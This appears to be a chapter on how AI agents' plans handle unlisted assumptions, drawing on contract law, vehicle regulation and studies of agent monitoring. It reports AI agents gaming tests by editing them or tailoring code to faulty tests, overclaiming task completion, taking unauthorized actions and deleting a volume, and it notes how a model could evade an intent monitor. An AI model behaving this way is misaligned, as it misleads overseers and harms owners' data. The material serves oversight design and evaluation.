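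> The chance that tonight's backup fails, from any cause, is below about 1% (95% confidence). This estimate is based on 300 nightly backups run on the current server from February 2 to November 28, 2026. Staff restored a test copy from each one, and none failed. The estimate does not cover year-end processing, deliberate interference, or any change to the server since November 28.

A reviewer can check the number of backups, ask whether staff really restored a copy from each one, and find out what has changed since November 28.

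Moving the customer database to a new server has no such record, so the plan has to use similar projects:

> The company has moved 25 databases since 2021. In 4 of those moves, something the plan had not listed stopped or delayed the work. On that record, the chance of an unlisted problem this time is about 16%, but with so few moves it could be anywhere from 5% to 36%. None of the 25 databases was as large as this one.

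The sixteen percent figure comes from plans that also had lists of assumptions, whose writers presumably thought they had covered what mattered. Having five well-checked assumptions is therefore not enough reason to dismiss it, though it may seem alarming. The wide range is a reason to rehearse the move on a copy of the database, which would provide at least one run on the new server.

A reviewer may want a single figure for the whole plan. The *Probabilistic Reasoning* chapter describes a standard way to combine several possible causes of one event, with a "leak node" for miscellaneous causes that nobody has listed. Suppose that one listed assumption has a 1% chance of being false and another has a 2% chance, that either would stop the plan, and that the leak is 16%. If the three are independent, the plan succeeds with probability:

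0.99 × 0.98 × 0.84 ≈ 0.81

The chance of failure is about 19%, and most of it comes from causes left off the list, so further checks on the two listed assumptions would hardly help. The calculation works only if the leak, the probability of failure from unlisted causes, excludes the listed ones. The backup figure of 1% already includes the listed causes, so adding their probabilities to it would count them twice.

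If a figure comes only from the planner's judgment, the plan should label it a guess. A planner with no relevant record can write "unknown", which is more informative than an invented 1%. The reviewer can then decide whether to rehearse the plan or look for one made of steps the company has run before.

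## Setting rules for conditions the list does not mention

Even if a company knows from its records that about one plan in six meets an unlisted problem, it still has to decide what an AI agent should do when a step depends on a condition the list omits. The agent could assume the condition holds and continue, treat anything unlisted as forbidden and stop, or ask a person. Its owner could also let it continue after deciding in advance who pays if something goes wrong. Courts and vehicle regulators have experience with all of these rules.

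### A burnt music hall and a postponed coronation

Contract law has to decide what a promise means when something happens that the contract doesn't mention. For a long time, English courts held that a person who makes an unqualified promise must keep it or pay. In *Paradine v. Jane*, from the 1640s, a tenant still owed rent for land that an enemy had kept him from using, because the lease could have provided for that. American courts adopted the same rule. *Revolting Developments* (Wirtz, 2012) describes a contractor in St. Paul, Minnesota, who agreed in 1868 to put up a building on land that turned out to be quicksand. The building collapsed at three stories, and collapsed again when he tried a second time. The court held that he should have drained the site, and that the fault was his alone for promising without conditions.

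*Taylor v. Caldwell* (1863) made an important exception. In May 1861, the firm of Caldwell & Bishop agreed to let Taylor & Lewis use the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall in London for four days of concerts that summer, at £100 a day. The judgment, as it appears in the legal database Trans-Lex, includes the agreement, which provides for a band of 35 to 40 players, a wizard, Grecian statues and boats on the lake. The agreement makes the water sports depend on the weather and the ballet on permission, but it doesn't mention fire. On June 11, six days before the first concert, an accidental fire destroyed the hall, and Taylor & Lewis sued for what they had spent on advertising and preparations.

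Justice Blackburn found that neither side had thought of such a disaster, but both must have known from the start that there could be no concerts without the hall. He held that such a contract includes an implied condition that excuses both sides if the thing it depends on perishes through no fault of theirs. He reasoned that people making such contracts would generally agree to the condition if somebody raised it. Caldwell & Bishop therefore didn't have to supply a hall, and Taylor & Lewis owed no rent. Taylor & Lewis still bore the loss of the money spent on advertisements.

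The excuse doesn't cover a failure that the promisor caused. Blackburn cited an old case in which a ferryman had promised to carry a horse safely across a river. The horse drowned, and the ferryman had to pay only because he had overloaded the boat.

Forty years later, the Court of Appeal extended the exception to a case in which nothing had perished. C. S. Henry had agreed to pay £75 to use Paul Krell's flat on Pall Mall in the daytime on June 26 and 27, 1902. Edward VII's coronation processions were due to pass the windows on those days, but the letters that made up the contract didn't mention the coronation, as Trans-Lex's *Krell v. Henry* (1903) records. The king fell ill and the processions did not take place. Henry could still have used the flat on both days, but the court excused him from paying the remaining £50.

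Lord Justice Vaughan Williams considered what the foundation of the contract was, whether the event had prevented its performance, and whether the parties could reasonably have had such an event in mind. He found evidence of the foundation outside the contract. A notice in the window of Krell's flat offered views of the procession, and the housekeeper had pointed out the good view to Henry. Vaughan Williams contrasted this with a passenger who hires a cab to Epsom at a high price on Derby day. That contract would still bind both parties if the race became impossible. Any other cab would have done as well, so the race was only the passenger's reason for the trip. Lord Justice Romer agreed about the flat, but with some doubt, because the parties might have realized that a procession can be postponed and left that risk with Henry.

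A plan can also stop serving its purpose while every step still works. Suppose a company makes a nightly backup so that it can recover if it loses its main server. If somebody moves the storage account onto that same server, the backup can finish on time, with every listed condition true, and still be useless because it would be lost with the server. An agent that has only the steps and the assumption list has no reason to stop. If the plan also includes a sentence stating its purpose, the agent can notice that the backup no longer serves it, and can catch many other problems that nobody would think to list.

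### Whose assumption counts

Section 261 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US law, excuses a party if an event makes performance impracticable without that party's fault and the contract rested on the "basic assumption" that the event would not occur. The excuse doesn't apply if the contract's language or the circumstances indicate otherwise. Section 265 covers cases like Henry's, in which performance is possible but has lost its main purpose. Dagan and Somech's *When Contract's Basic Assumptions Fail* describes a basic assumption as a belief that both parties take for granted.

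"Impracticable" is a hard standard to meet. When Egypt closed the Suez Canal in 1956, a ship carrying wheat from the United States to Iran had to go around Africa. The detour added 3,000 miles to a 10,000-mile voyage and about $44,000 to a contract price of about $306,000. The court refused the shipping company any relief. An extra cost of that size is a normal risk of making a promise. Likewise, an agent shouldn't abandon a plan because one step takes 14% longer than expected.

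Legal scholars disagree about whose assumption should matter. Eisenberg (2010), in *Impossibility, Impracticability, and Frustration*, would normally grant relief if both parties tacitly and wrongly treated some circumstance as certain, and a court would have granted relief had they stated the assumption. Wirtz objects that courts often can't know what the other party assumed. In an Arizona case, buyers acquired leases on desert land to grow jojoba, which needed a lot of water, and then learned that they couldn't drill deep enough to reach any. The trial judge found that the sellers had also assumed there was water, but the sellers may equally have thought that the buyers were taking a big gamble. Wirtz would look only at whether the promisor's own assumption was reasonable.

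Wirtz's test suits AI plans better. A model's later account of what it took for granted is weak evidence, and a reviewer who approved a plan in two minutes may have assumed nothing about the storage account. Other people can still investigate whether a competent planner with access to the same files would have looked first. The Restatement has a similar standard for assumptions that are already false when the parties sign. Section 266 excuses a party only if it had "no reason to know" of the facts that made them false. The agent at PocketOS would fail that test because it could have read the hosting company's documentation before deleting a volume.

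### Settling in advance who pays

These rules are defaults, and the parties can replace them. One party can promise to perform "come hell or high water", or the contract can include a force majeure clause, which lists the events that will excuse a failure to perform.

Listing specific events can narrow a contract's excuse for non-performance. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), the tenant of a roller-skating rink had to carry $1 million of liability insurance. Its insurer declined to renew the policy for reasons unrelated to the tenant, who could not find the required cover elsewhere. The lease excused failures due to strikes, riots, war, bad weather and "other similar causes". New York's highest court held that losing insurance was not similar enough to the listed events. A plan that lets an agent stop for "a full disk, a failed login or similar problems" could be read just as narrowly,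 so its author should state whether the examples limit the general words.

The parties can also assign a loss without naming its causes. In a case that Wirtz describes, Wegematic sold the US government computers it had advertised as "a truly revolutionary system". The contract fixed the damages for late delivery. Wegematic then reported unforeseen engineering difficulties and asked a court to excuse it. The court refused, because a manufacturer could otherwise win orders with confident claims and leave the buyer to bear the risk that those claims were only hopes. A company that buys an AI agent because of similar claims could ask for similar terms, such as a fixed sum for every hour that the agent's mistake keeps a system down.

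In 1977, Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield argued that courts should place such losses on whichever party can bear them more cheaply. Businesses don't seem to want this. A scholar named Benoliel tested the theory and found that most sophisticated firms kept the traditional excuse in their contracts, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. Assigning the loss also can't repair every harm, because a payment can make up for a late delivery but can't bring back the only copy of a database.

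### Making the better-informed party speak

Blackburn filled the gap about fire with what he thought most people would have agreed to. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner showed that it can be useful to choose a default that one party would not want, which they called a penalty default. That party then has to speak up to avoid it, which gives the other party information.

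One of their examples is *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854). A mill's crankshaft broke, and the owners sent it by carrier as the pattern for a new one. The carrier was late, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to award the lost profits because, as it saw the facts, nobody had told the carrier that the mill couldn't run without the shaft.

An invented example shows why this can help. Suppose a carrier has 100 customers. A late delivery would cost 90 of them £10 each and the other ten £200 each. One ordinary delivery in five is late, but a special messenger, who is never late, costs an extra £15. If the carrier must pay every customer's full loss, lateness costs it an average of £5.80 per delivery, so it sends everything the ordinary way. The ten customers have no reason to identify themselves, since they will recover their losses anyway and might have to pay more. Now suppose that a customer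 who says nothing can recover only £10. Each of the ten then expects to lose £38 that the carrier won't repay, and so will pay £15 for the messenger. Each of these deliveries saves £25, because the messenger prevents an expected loss of £40.

US courts treat missing terms in a similar way. If a sales contract omits the price, they will supply a reasonable one, but they won't enforce a contract that omits the quantity. Ayres and Gertner's explanation is that the parties can state a quantity far more easily than a court can work one out. Eric Posner argued in 2006 that contract law contains no true penalty defaults. Even if he is right, someone writing a new rule can still use the idea.

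An AI planner knows what it has read, so a company could make it disclose where it looked by ruling that no step may run unless its default clause names the search behind it. The people who run the system know which data they couldn't replace, so the company could also require them to label those data. But it would be harsh to let an agent delete whatever nobody had labeled. A penalty default draws out information only if the silent party knows about the rule, and Wirtz's contractor on the quicksand shows what happens to people who don't. A model also doesn't pay damages, so the penalty has to be a rejected plan or a bill to the model's supplier.

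### Known and foreseeable circumstances

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to give the organizations using them instructions covering "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect the systems' accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The instructions must also cover any known or foreseeable circumstance in which the intended use, or reasonably foreseeable misuse, may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

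If the duty covered only the conditions a provider knows about, a provider could shorten its instructions by not looking for others. Extending the duty to "foreseeable" conditions adds those the provider ought to have found, but that depends on how hard it ought to have looked. Even a hawk flying over a boat's exhaust stack is foreseeable in one sense, because McCarthy thought of it.

The word "foreseeable" has also caused trouble in contract law. Some American courts reason that the parties should have provided for any foreseeable event, so if the contract doesn't mention one, the promisor bears the risk. The Restatement rejects this reasoning and says that even a party who foresaw an event might still deserve to be excused. Wirtz agrees with the Restatement and would consider whether the promisor acted reasonably in disregarding the risk. A company that uses "foreseeable" in its own rule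 for assumption lists can avoid much of this argument by specifying how much effort to spend looking for risks. For example, the rule could require the list to include "anything that two hours with the logs, the documentation and last year's incident reports would reveal".

Article 13 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU passed an amending law to postpone it. That law entered into force on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. Even then, the article will cover a provider's general instructions for systems in fields such as hiring and credit scoring, but it won't require a list of assumptions for each plan an agent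 makes.

### Operating only within declared conditions

Regulators of automated driving presume the opposite of what Blackburn does. A manufacturer declares an operational design domain, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines as the conditions under which an automated driving feature is designed to operate. The car may drive itself only while those conditions hold.

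In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft rules require manufacturers to describe the system's operating domain, including geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

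A car can meet all of these conditions and still come across a mattress in its lane. The descriptions also have more basic gaps. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from an engineering group at the University of Warwick, corrects a sentence in the guidance because the design domain doesn't include traffic behavior. Two cities can have the same roads, weather and speed limits but drivers who respond differently to a yellow light. In another proposal, WMG points out that the conditions depend on one another, down to their particular values. For example, a car might be safe at 60 km/h on a dry road and at 40 km/h in heavy rain, but not at 60 km/h in heavy rain. Ten conditions with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations.

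A rule to stop outside the domain therefore still relies on a default assumption that, inside the domain, nothing missing from the description will make driving unsafe. The UN rules address this with general duties. Manufacturers must show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human, and they must monitor its performance on the road. According to Sidley, they must also investigate safety-relevant occurrences and learn from them.

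An AI agent could not follow an instruction to stop whenever a step depends on an unlisted condition, because every step does. A usable rule confines the agent to an area whose limits it can recognize, such as one directory and a short list of commands. The agent assumes that nothing is wrong inside that area, so the area should contain nothing whose loss would be serious.

### Asking a person, and what to do without an answer

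A car with Level 3 automation drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over on request. Because that person may be asleep, China's new standard for such cars, GB 44721:2026, requires the car to carry out a "minimum risk maneuver" if nobody takes over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the car must be able to change lanes as part of this maneuver, presumably because stopping in a fast lane is itself dangerous. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027.

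Stopping can be just as dangerous for an agent halfway through moving a customer database, because half the new orders may be on the old server and half on the new one. The plan needs a safe place to stop, such as the point where all customers are back on the old server and no order is missing.

Whoever writes a rule about asking for permission also has to decide how to treat no reply. The UN's vehicle treaty counts silence as consent. In a notice to member countries, the United Nations (2026) explains that a draft regulation on automated driving will count as adopted unless enough of them object within six months. Six months gives a government time to read the draft. An agent that asks for permission at 3 a.m., waits ten minutes and then deletes a volume also counts silence as consent, but the owner was asleep and had no chance to object.

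A single event can also trigger many requests at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The company said afterwards that its cars could treat these as four-way stops but sometimes asked staff for confirmation. So many cars asked at once that replies were slow, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

People who give work to coding agents usually leave out most of what a program needs. Spec Kit, a set of free templates that GitHub released in September 2025, has the agent write a specification before it writes any code. In the first templates, GitHub told the agent not to guess and to mark every ambiguity with a question, for example when a request for a login system doesn't specify how users will log in. Later that autumn, GitHub changed the instructions to have the agent make informed guesses,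 record them in an assumptions section, and ask the user at most three questions, reserved for important choices with no reasonable default. The new instructions included the login method in a list of things not to ask about.

The revised rule works well for a draft, because the user can correct a wrong guess before any code depends on it. But the limit on questions stays the same however much is at stake. If a request leaves open five questions about who may see medical records, the AI will have to guess at least two of the answers. The user then has to read the assumptions section as carefully as the questions.

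### Matching the rule to the step

The best rule for a step depends on whether anyone can undo it, what stopping would cost, and whether somebody else knows more than the agent. Let *q* be the chance that an unlisted condition is false and makes the step harmful, and *L* the loss if it does. Let *A* be the cost of asking a person, *r* the chance that the person would catch the problem, and *S* the cost of not taking the step. The expected costs are:

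Proceed: q × L
Ask: A + q × (1 − r) × L
Stop: S

The formula for asking omits the cost of dropping the step after an objection, which is small when *q* is small. The figures below are invented, and all of them use $2 for *A* and 80% for *r*.

| Step | *q* | *L* | Proceed | Ask | Stop | Cheapest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a configuration file | 1% | $1 | $0.01 | $2.00 | $20 | proceed |
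| Email one colleague | 2% | $50 | $1 | $2.20 | $20 | proceed |
| Email 5,000 customers | 2% | $20,000 | $400 | $82 | $500 | ask |
| Delete a volume that staff can restore for 48 hours | 2% | $500 | $10 | $4 | $50 | ask |
| Delete a volume with no other copy | 2% | $200,000 | $4,000 | $802 | $50 | stop |

Reading a file is usually harmless, but an agent can't undo it. If the file contains patients' records or instructions an attacker planted, the loss could be far more than $1. For emails, the number of recipients matters most. A company can also make a mass email partly reversible by holding it in a queue for an hour, which lowers *L* just as the 48 hours do for a deletion.

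Stopping is the best rule for the last deletion because keeping an unwanted volume costs only a little storage. Asking is much worse, since the person misses one problem in five and each missed problem costs $200,000. Perhaps nobody knows *q* for a step the agent has never taken, but the company only needs to know whether it is above 1 in 4,000, the point at which stopping becomes cheaper than proceeding. Once someone has made a copy and confirmed that it can be restored, the possible loss is much smaller and the agent can ask instead of stopping.

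Assigning the loss in advance changes who pays, and so who has a reason to reduce the risk, but it doesn't lower any figure in the table. It suits steps for which proceeding is already the cheapest rule.

Strict rules also halt useful work, which is easy to overlook because nobody writes an incident report about a job that an agent never did. Wirtz similarly argues that if people entering contracts had to bear every extraordinary risk, some would turn down deals that carried only normal ones. On the table's figures, stopping before 200 harmless file reads a day costs the company $4,000 a day, as much as the expected loss from proceeding with the worst deletion. People who face constant stops may also start approving everything or give the agent wider permissions, leaving the company less protected than it would be under a milder rule.

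A company can check whether a rule is too strict by recording how many stops reveal a real problem. Suppose 1 stop in 100 does, each stop costs $20, and the problem would have cost $500. The company then spends $2,000 on stops for every $500 it saves, and should relax the rule for that kind of step. If the problem would have cost $200,000, the rule would be well worth keeping at the same rate.

For an agent that does routine office work, the resulting clause might read:

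> If this plan depends on a condition missing from the list, the agent may still read files in the project directory and email colleagues. It must ask the project's owner before emailing customers or deleting data, and it must not delete data unless staff have restored a test copy. If the owner does not reply within an hour, the agent leaves the email unsent and the data in place, and reports this.

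If a colleague in finance is the only person who uses the data, the clause should name that colleague instead of the owner.

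## Testing whether the list reveals failures

An agent can report a problem with an unlisted condition only if it notices the problem. Suppose someone closes the firewall port that the nightly backup needs. If the port isn't on the agent's list, the agent can confirm every listed assumption and the backup will still fail. The plan needs a check that detects the failure even if nobody thought of the port.

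### Causes and outcomes

A cause check tests whether one condition holds, such as whether the backup program has a valid key. An outcome check tests whether the plan is achieving its intended result. For example, staff could restore this morning's backup on a test server. If the backup depends on 50 conditions and the list contains five, cause checks on the list can catch failures of only those five. But the test restore will fail if any unmet condition stops the backup, whether or not that condition is on the list.

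Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* makes a similar distinction between symptoms, which show what is broken, and causes, which show why. Private content that anyone can read is a symptom, and the cause might be a software release that dropped the access rules. Google advises spending much more effort on catching symptoms than causes. It also notes that one team's symptom can be another team's cause. Slow database reads are a symptom for the database engineers but a cause for the engineers whose website is slow. Similarly, "backup finished" is an outcome for whoever runs the scheduler, but someone who has lost a database needs a working copy. A plan should therefore define its outcome from the point of view of the person who will rely on it.

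An agent's own report of success is not an outcome check. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents given one try at each computer-aided design task claimed to have finished in 153 of 156 attempts, but only 64% of those claims were correct.

Outcome checks also fit the logic of defaults. *Addressing the Qualification Problem in FLUX*, by Martin and Thielscher, describes a planning program that assumes each action will succeed, monitors it, and withdraws a default if the action fails or lacks its intended effect. *Intelligent Execution Monitoring in Dynamic Environments*, by Fichtner, Großmann and Thielscher (2003), applies this approach to an office delivery robot. The robot assumes that it can find the recipient and that the parcel isn't lost. If a delivery fails, it considers whether one of these assumptions was false or whether it gave the parcel to the wrong person earlier, starting with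 the most likely explanation. The programmer can also add an "inexplicable failure", like Thielscher's miraculous failures, for the robot to fall back on when no other explanation fits. But the robot must still be able to detect that the delivery failed.

### Programs that declare their assumptions

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested whether declared assumptions reveal failures. They had AI agents write programs that carry out a task without calling a model at each step. Each agent ran its program, studied the failures and revised the code until the program scored well. In some of the program formats, the agent also had to declare the assumptions its rules relied on and write a check for each. The researchers then froze the programs, changed something in their surroundings, and recorded whether the checks raised an alarm.

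| Domain | Task | Example of a hidden change |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | An arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers | The submarine's torpedoes destroy divers |
| Kangaroo | An arcade game with platforms and ladders | Fifteen walking steps in a row trigger a jump |
| Craftax | A survival game | A crafting table costs six wood instead of two |
| Service autoscaling | Adding and removing servers as demand changes | New servers take 15 minutes to start instead of three |
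| AppWorld | Compiling a daily report from simulated apps | Payment records swap the sender and the receiver |

Separate AI sessions, which never saw the programs, wrote all but nine of the changes. The researchers call these blind changes. They kept a change only if they had evidence that the task was still possible.

At each step, a check could confirm its assumption, contradict it or do neither. In most domains, a run raised an alarm once any assumption had been contradicted at least three times and more often than it was confirmed. In AppWorld, one contradiction was enough to raise an alarm.

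The researchers ran each program ten times under each change. Write J⁰ for its average score in the original environment and J⁻ for its average after the change. The program fails when:

J⁻ < ½ J⁰

A program that normally rescues 3.6 divers per game therefore fails if it averages fewer than 1.8. A miss is a failure in which the checks raise an alarm in fewer than half of the ten runs. A false alarm is an alarm in a run where nothing has changed. The researchers counted alarms separately when something had changed but the program still worked.

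They compared the programs' own checks with two alternatives, an outcome rule and a general monitor. The outcome rule raises an alarm when a run's successes, such as rescues or levels cleared, fall below half of the program's average over 20 normal runs. The general monitor learns the normal ranges of many recorded quantities and raises an alarm when a run falls outside them. The table shows the share of failures each method missed for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

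| | Failures | Own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Service autoscaling | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | not available | 61% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The checks missed more than half of the failures in every domain except Craftax. In the three of those domains where the program could detect its own successes, the outcome rule missed less than a tenth of the failures. It raised needless alarms in at most 5% of unchanged runs and at most 11% of cases where the program coped with a change. The general monitor caught about as many failures, but in those three domains it also raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of the cases where the program coped. In Craftax the monitor was useless, because it raised an alarm on 68% of unchanged days.

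The outcome rule had two advantages over the programs' own checks. Its threshold is nearly the same as the study's definition of failure, and it used records of normal runs, which the checks did not have. The comparison is still fair as practical advice, since a company can usually decide what counts as failure and keep such records. The exact percentages are less certain, because five changes caused 187 of the 295 failures among all the Codex programs in the main Seaquest test, and few programs in the other games had checks. When the researchers pooled the programs with ordinary instructions and allowed for the small number of changes, they could be confident only in AppWorld that the checks missed more than half of the failures.

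Making the checks more sensitive didn't solve the problem. In Seaquest, an alarm after any single contradiction would have reduced the misses to 11%, but it would also have gone off in 79% of normal games.

The missed failures were usually fixable. When called back without being told what had changed, Codex repaired 69 of 77 missed failures in one set of Seaquest tests, all 37 in service autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. These totals include programs with no checks. Giving Codex a report on what had gone wrong made no clear difference. An outcome check doesn't identify the cause of a failure, but in these tasks Codex could usually make the repair without being told the cause.

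### The divers who swim away

One of the Seaquest programs shows how a correct check can miss a total failure. Its rule for collecting divers had three assumptions, about steering, the oxygen that actions use, and picking up divers. The third assumption was that touching a visible diver adds one to the number on board if there is room. The check for this assumption ran at every step but produced a result only when the submarine was touching the diver it was chasing.

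Under one of the blind changes, any diver in the submarine's lane and within 40 pixels of it turned and swam away. The submarine kept chasing but never touched a diver, so the check produced no result in any of the ten games. Steering and oxygen worked as before. Rescues fell from 3.6 per game to zero, but no alarm went off.

The assumption has the form "if the submarine touches a diver, the number on board rises". A statement of this form can't be false when its "if" part never happens. The program also relied on the submarine touching the diver it chased, which the agent had neither stated nor checked. A backup program's list can have the same defect. If it contains only "every copy the program writes is complete", a program that writes no copies never violates it.

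Cao and colleagues found that counting how often each check confirms its assumption would have exposed most such failures. They measured how often each Seaquest check contradicted its assumption in normal games and set an alarm for unusual counts, but this missed 61% of the failures. When the alarm also covered unusual numbers of confirmations, it missed 15% and went off in about 4% of normal games. They had chosen the settings on the same data, but the alarm still missed only 11% to 20% of failures in other Codex programs. It missed 48% in programs by six other models.

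A reviewer can apply this finding without statistics. Each check should report how many times it returned a conclusive result, and someone should know roughly what count to expect. If the backup checks normally report by 6 a.m., a missing report at that time should count as an alarm.

### Telling the agent what the checks are for

Cao and colleagues then added a paragraph to the instructions explaining that the program would run with nobody watching, that its surroundings might change, and that the agent could return to repair it only if an assumption broke. For each of two domains, Codex wrote 16 new programs with the paragraph and 16 without it. In Seaquest, the checks missed 69% of failures without the paragraph and 6% with it. In AppWorld, the miss rate fell from 95% to 0%, but the 0% is based on only eight changes that caused failures, so the true rate could be as high as 37%.

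The difference came from outcome checks that the agents added to their lists. Their checks on causes were no better than before. In Seaquest, all 16 programs with the paragraph included an assumption that rescues would keep happening within some time limit, and none of the others did. Without these outcome checks, the new programs would have missed 70% of the failures. False alarms rose modestly, from 6% to 10% of normal games.

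An AppWorld program can't directly verify that its report is correct, so Codex wrote checks that got the same information in different ways and compared the results. For example, asking an app for a filtered list should give the same result as getting the whole list and filtering it. The checks raised no alarms on normal days.

Three open models gained little or nothing from the paragraph in AppWorld:

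| | Missed without the paragraph | Missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94% | 84% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 51% | 87% |
| gemma-4-31B | 86% | 100% |

Mistral's 51% is misleading, because half of its programs without the paragraph raised an alarm every day.

The paragraph explained a purpose and also told the agent to write assumptions that would fail whenever the program could no longer do its job, "whatever the reason". This instruction comes close to asking for an outcome check, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the explanation, so a company that wants the same result should include both. The instruction also differs from asking a model to list more preconditions, which produced no reliable improvement in the car-wash tests.

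Asking for wide coverage made the alarms useless. When the researchers asked Codex for a separate Seaquest monitor that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number, the resulting monitors missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8% of normal games. Telling Codex to keep only ranges that also held in a few more normal games reduced this to 99.6%. Checking many quantities can cause this even if each one rarely leaves its expected range. For example, if 200 independent quantities each do so in 2% of normal games, the chance of at least one alarm in a normal game is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

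### Comparing stated intent with recorded effects

An agent can also satisfy an outcome check by the wrong means, such as editing the tests a program is supposed to pass. In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) tried to expose such cheating by making an agent state the purpose of each command and comparing that statement with what the command did.

The EPISTEME system refuses to run a shell command unless the model assigns the command one of seven types and gives a reason. By choosing one of three types, such as collecting information, the model declares that the command will change nothing. The other four, such as cleaning up, allow changes. The system compares the files before and after each command and keeps a record that the agent can't edit. If a command changes a file after the model declared it would change nothing, the system records a contradiction.

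Bobadilla and colleagues ran two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, on 206 programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. An honest agent can't pass these tests and should report that they are faulty. The agents cheated in 49 of the 400 runs that finished. They edited the tests in 16 of these runs and tailored their code to the faulty tests in the other 33. The records revealed the cheating in 44 of the 49 runs, or 90%.

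In all 44 runs, human readers could recognize the cheating from the agent's stated reasons. One agent wrote that it would replace a formula with a table of the answers the tests expected. The automatic comparison found a contradiction in only three runs, all among the 44. Agents made most of their edits with a file-editing tool, where they state a reason but not a type, so the effects had no declared type to contradict. In three of the five runs where the cheating stayed hidden, the agent's reason described a problem with a test but didn't mention that the agent was changing the test.

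The 90% therefore depends mainly on how frank the models were. During these runs, the system did not act on what it found, so the agents had little to gain by being vague. A model could hide its cheating by giving a bland reason and using the file editor.

Somebody also has to use the declarations. In *Intent Contracts* (2026), agents that had to declare their intent took unauthorized actions in 10 of 96 runs when nobody read the declarations, and in 2 of 96 when a reviewer saw the stated intent before deciding whether to allow each command. However, the reviewed agents didn't complete the task in 87 of their 96 runs.

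Listing each step's effects in the plan can make the automatic comparison more effective. If the plan says that the backup step will write only to the storage account, any change the step makes to the live database contradicts the plan, even if the copy is perfect.

### Breaking conditions on purpose

A reviewer can test a list as Cao and colleagues tested their programs, by breaking a condition, finding out independently whether the plan has failed, and recording which checks raised an alarm. Software engineers already test live services this way. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a statement of their method, recommends choosing a measurable output that shows normal behavior, causing a realistic fault such as a server crash, and comparing the result with a control group. Its preferred approach is to test on the live system while limiting the harm the tests can do. A plan that deletes or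 overwrites data should run on a copy instead.

The person who picks the faults should not have read the list. In Seaquest, the programs' checks missed 39% of failures under the changes the researchers wrote themselves and 59% under the blind changes. The two sets may have differed in other ways, but a tester who knows the list can easily favor faults it covers.

Each fault also needs a matching run without it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses such pairs to test programs that check agents' work. It counts a missing verdict as a missed fault if the run contains the fault and as a false alarm if it doesn't, so a checker can't improve its score by skipping hard cases.

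In an invented test of the nightly backup, the list's three cause checks cover the key, the storage space and the old server. The outcome check restores the copy on a test server and counts its records.

| What the tester does | On the list? | Is the copy usable? | Cause checks | Outcome check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revokes the backup program's key | yes | no | alarm | alarm |
| Fills the storage account | yes | no | alarm | alarm |
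| Closes the firewall port | no | no | silent | alarm |
| Has the web application change data halfway through the copy | no | no | silent | silent |
| Turns off the old server | yes | yes | alarm | silent |
| Takes the web application offline | no | yes | silent | silent |
| Changes nothing | | yes | silent | silent |

The cause checks miss two of the four failures and raise a needless alarm about the old server. That run is still useful because it shows that the company can take the old server off its list.

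The outcome check misses one failure. When data changes halfway through the copying, the copy has the right number of records, but some orders don't match their payments. Counting records was a poor way to check whether the copy was correct, and the company could also compare orders with payments.

A perfect score on a small test doesn't rule out a high miss rate. If a tester breaks ten unlisted conditions and the checks catch all ten failures, the true miss rate could still be up to about 26%, using the calculation behind the rule of three at 95% confidence. The result also applies only to the kinds of fault that testers think of.

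False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose 10 backups in 1,000 fail, and a check catches nine of them but also goes off for 5% of the 990 that succeed. It will raise about 50 false alarms and nine real ones, so about 15% of its alarms will be real. Google warns that engineers skim or ignore frequent alarms, and doctors override prescription warnings in much the same way. Before accepting a check, the reviewer should estimate how many alarms it will raise in a normal month and identify who will answer them.

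### Outcomes that are hidden, delayed or too late

Sometimes nobody can see whether the result is right. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, studied services that ignore part of a request and return a plausible wrong answer with a code that means success. They found failures of this kind in 11 of 15 public research services. To catch them without knowing the right answer, their system sends extra requests and tests whether the counts add up. If N is the number of records that meet a condition, then:

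N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a company has 1,000 customers in France, and 300 of them have active accounts. The test checks whether the active and inactive counts add up to the total. A working service returns 300 for active accounts and 700 for inactive ones. A service that ignores the "active" filter returns 1,000 both times, so the sum is 2,000 instead of 1,000. The test can't catch a fault that keeps the counts consistent with each other. For example, if the service reads from last month's database, all three counts can be wrong and still add up.

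With no protection, agents using seven open models gave wrong counts in 74% of the runs with a planted fault. Warning them that the check had failed reduced this only to 70%, because they usually reported the number anyway. When the system withheld the number, wrong answers fell to 1.7%, and the agents mostly replied that they couldn't determine the count. A reviewer's test should therefore record what happened after each failed check, since an agent may mention the failure and proceed anyway.

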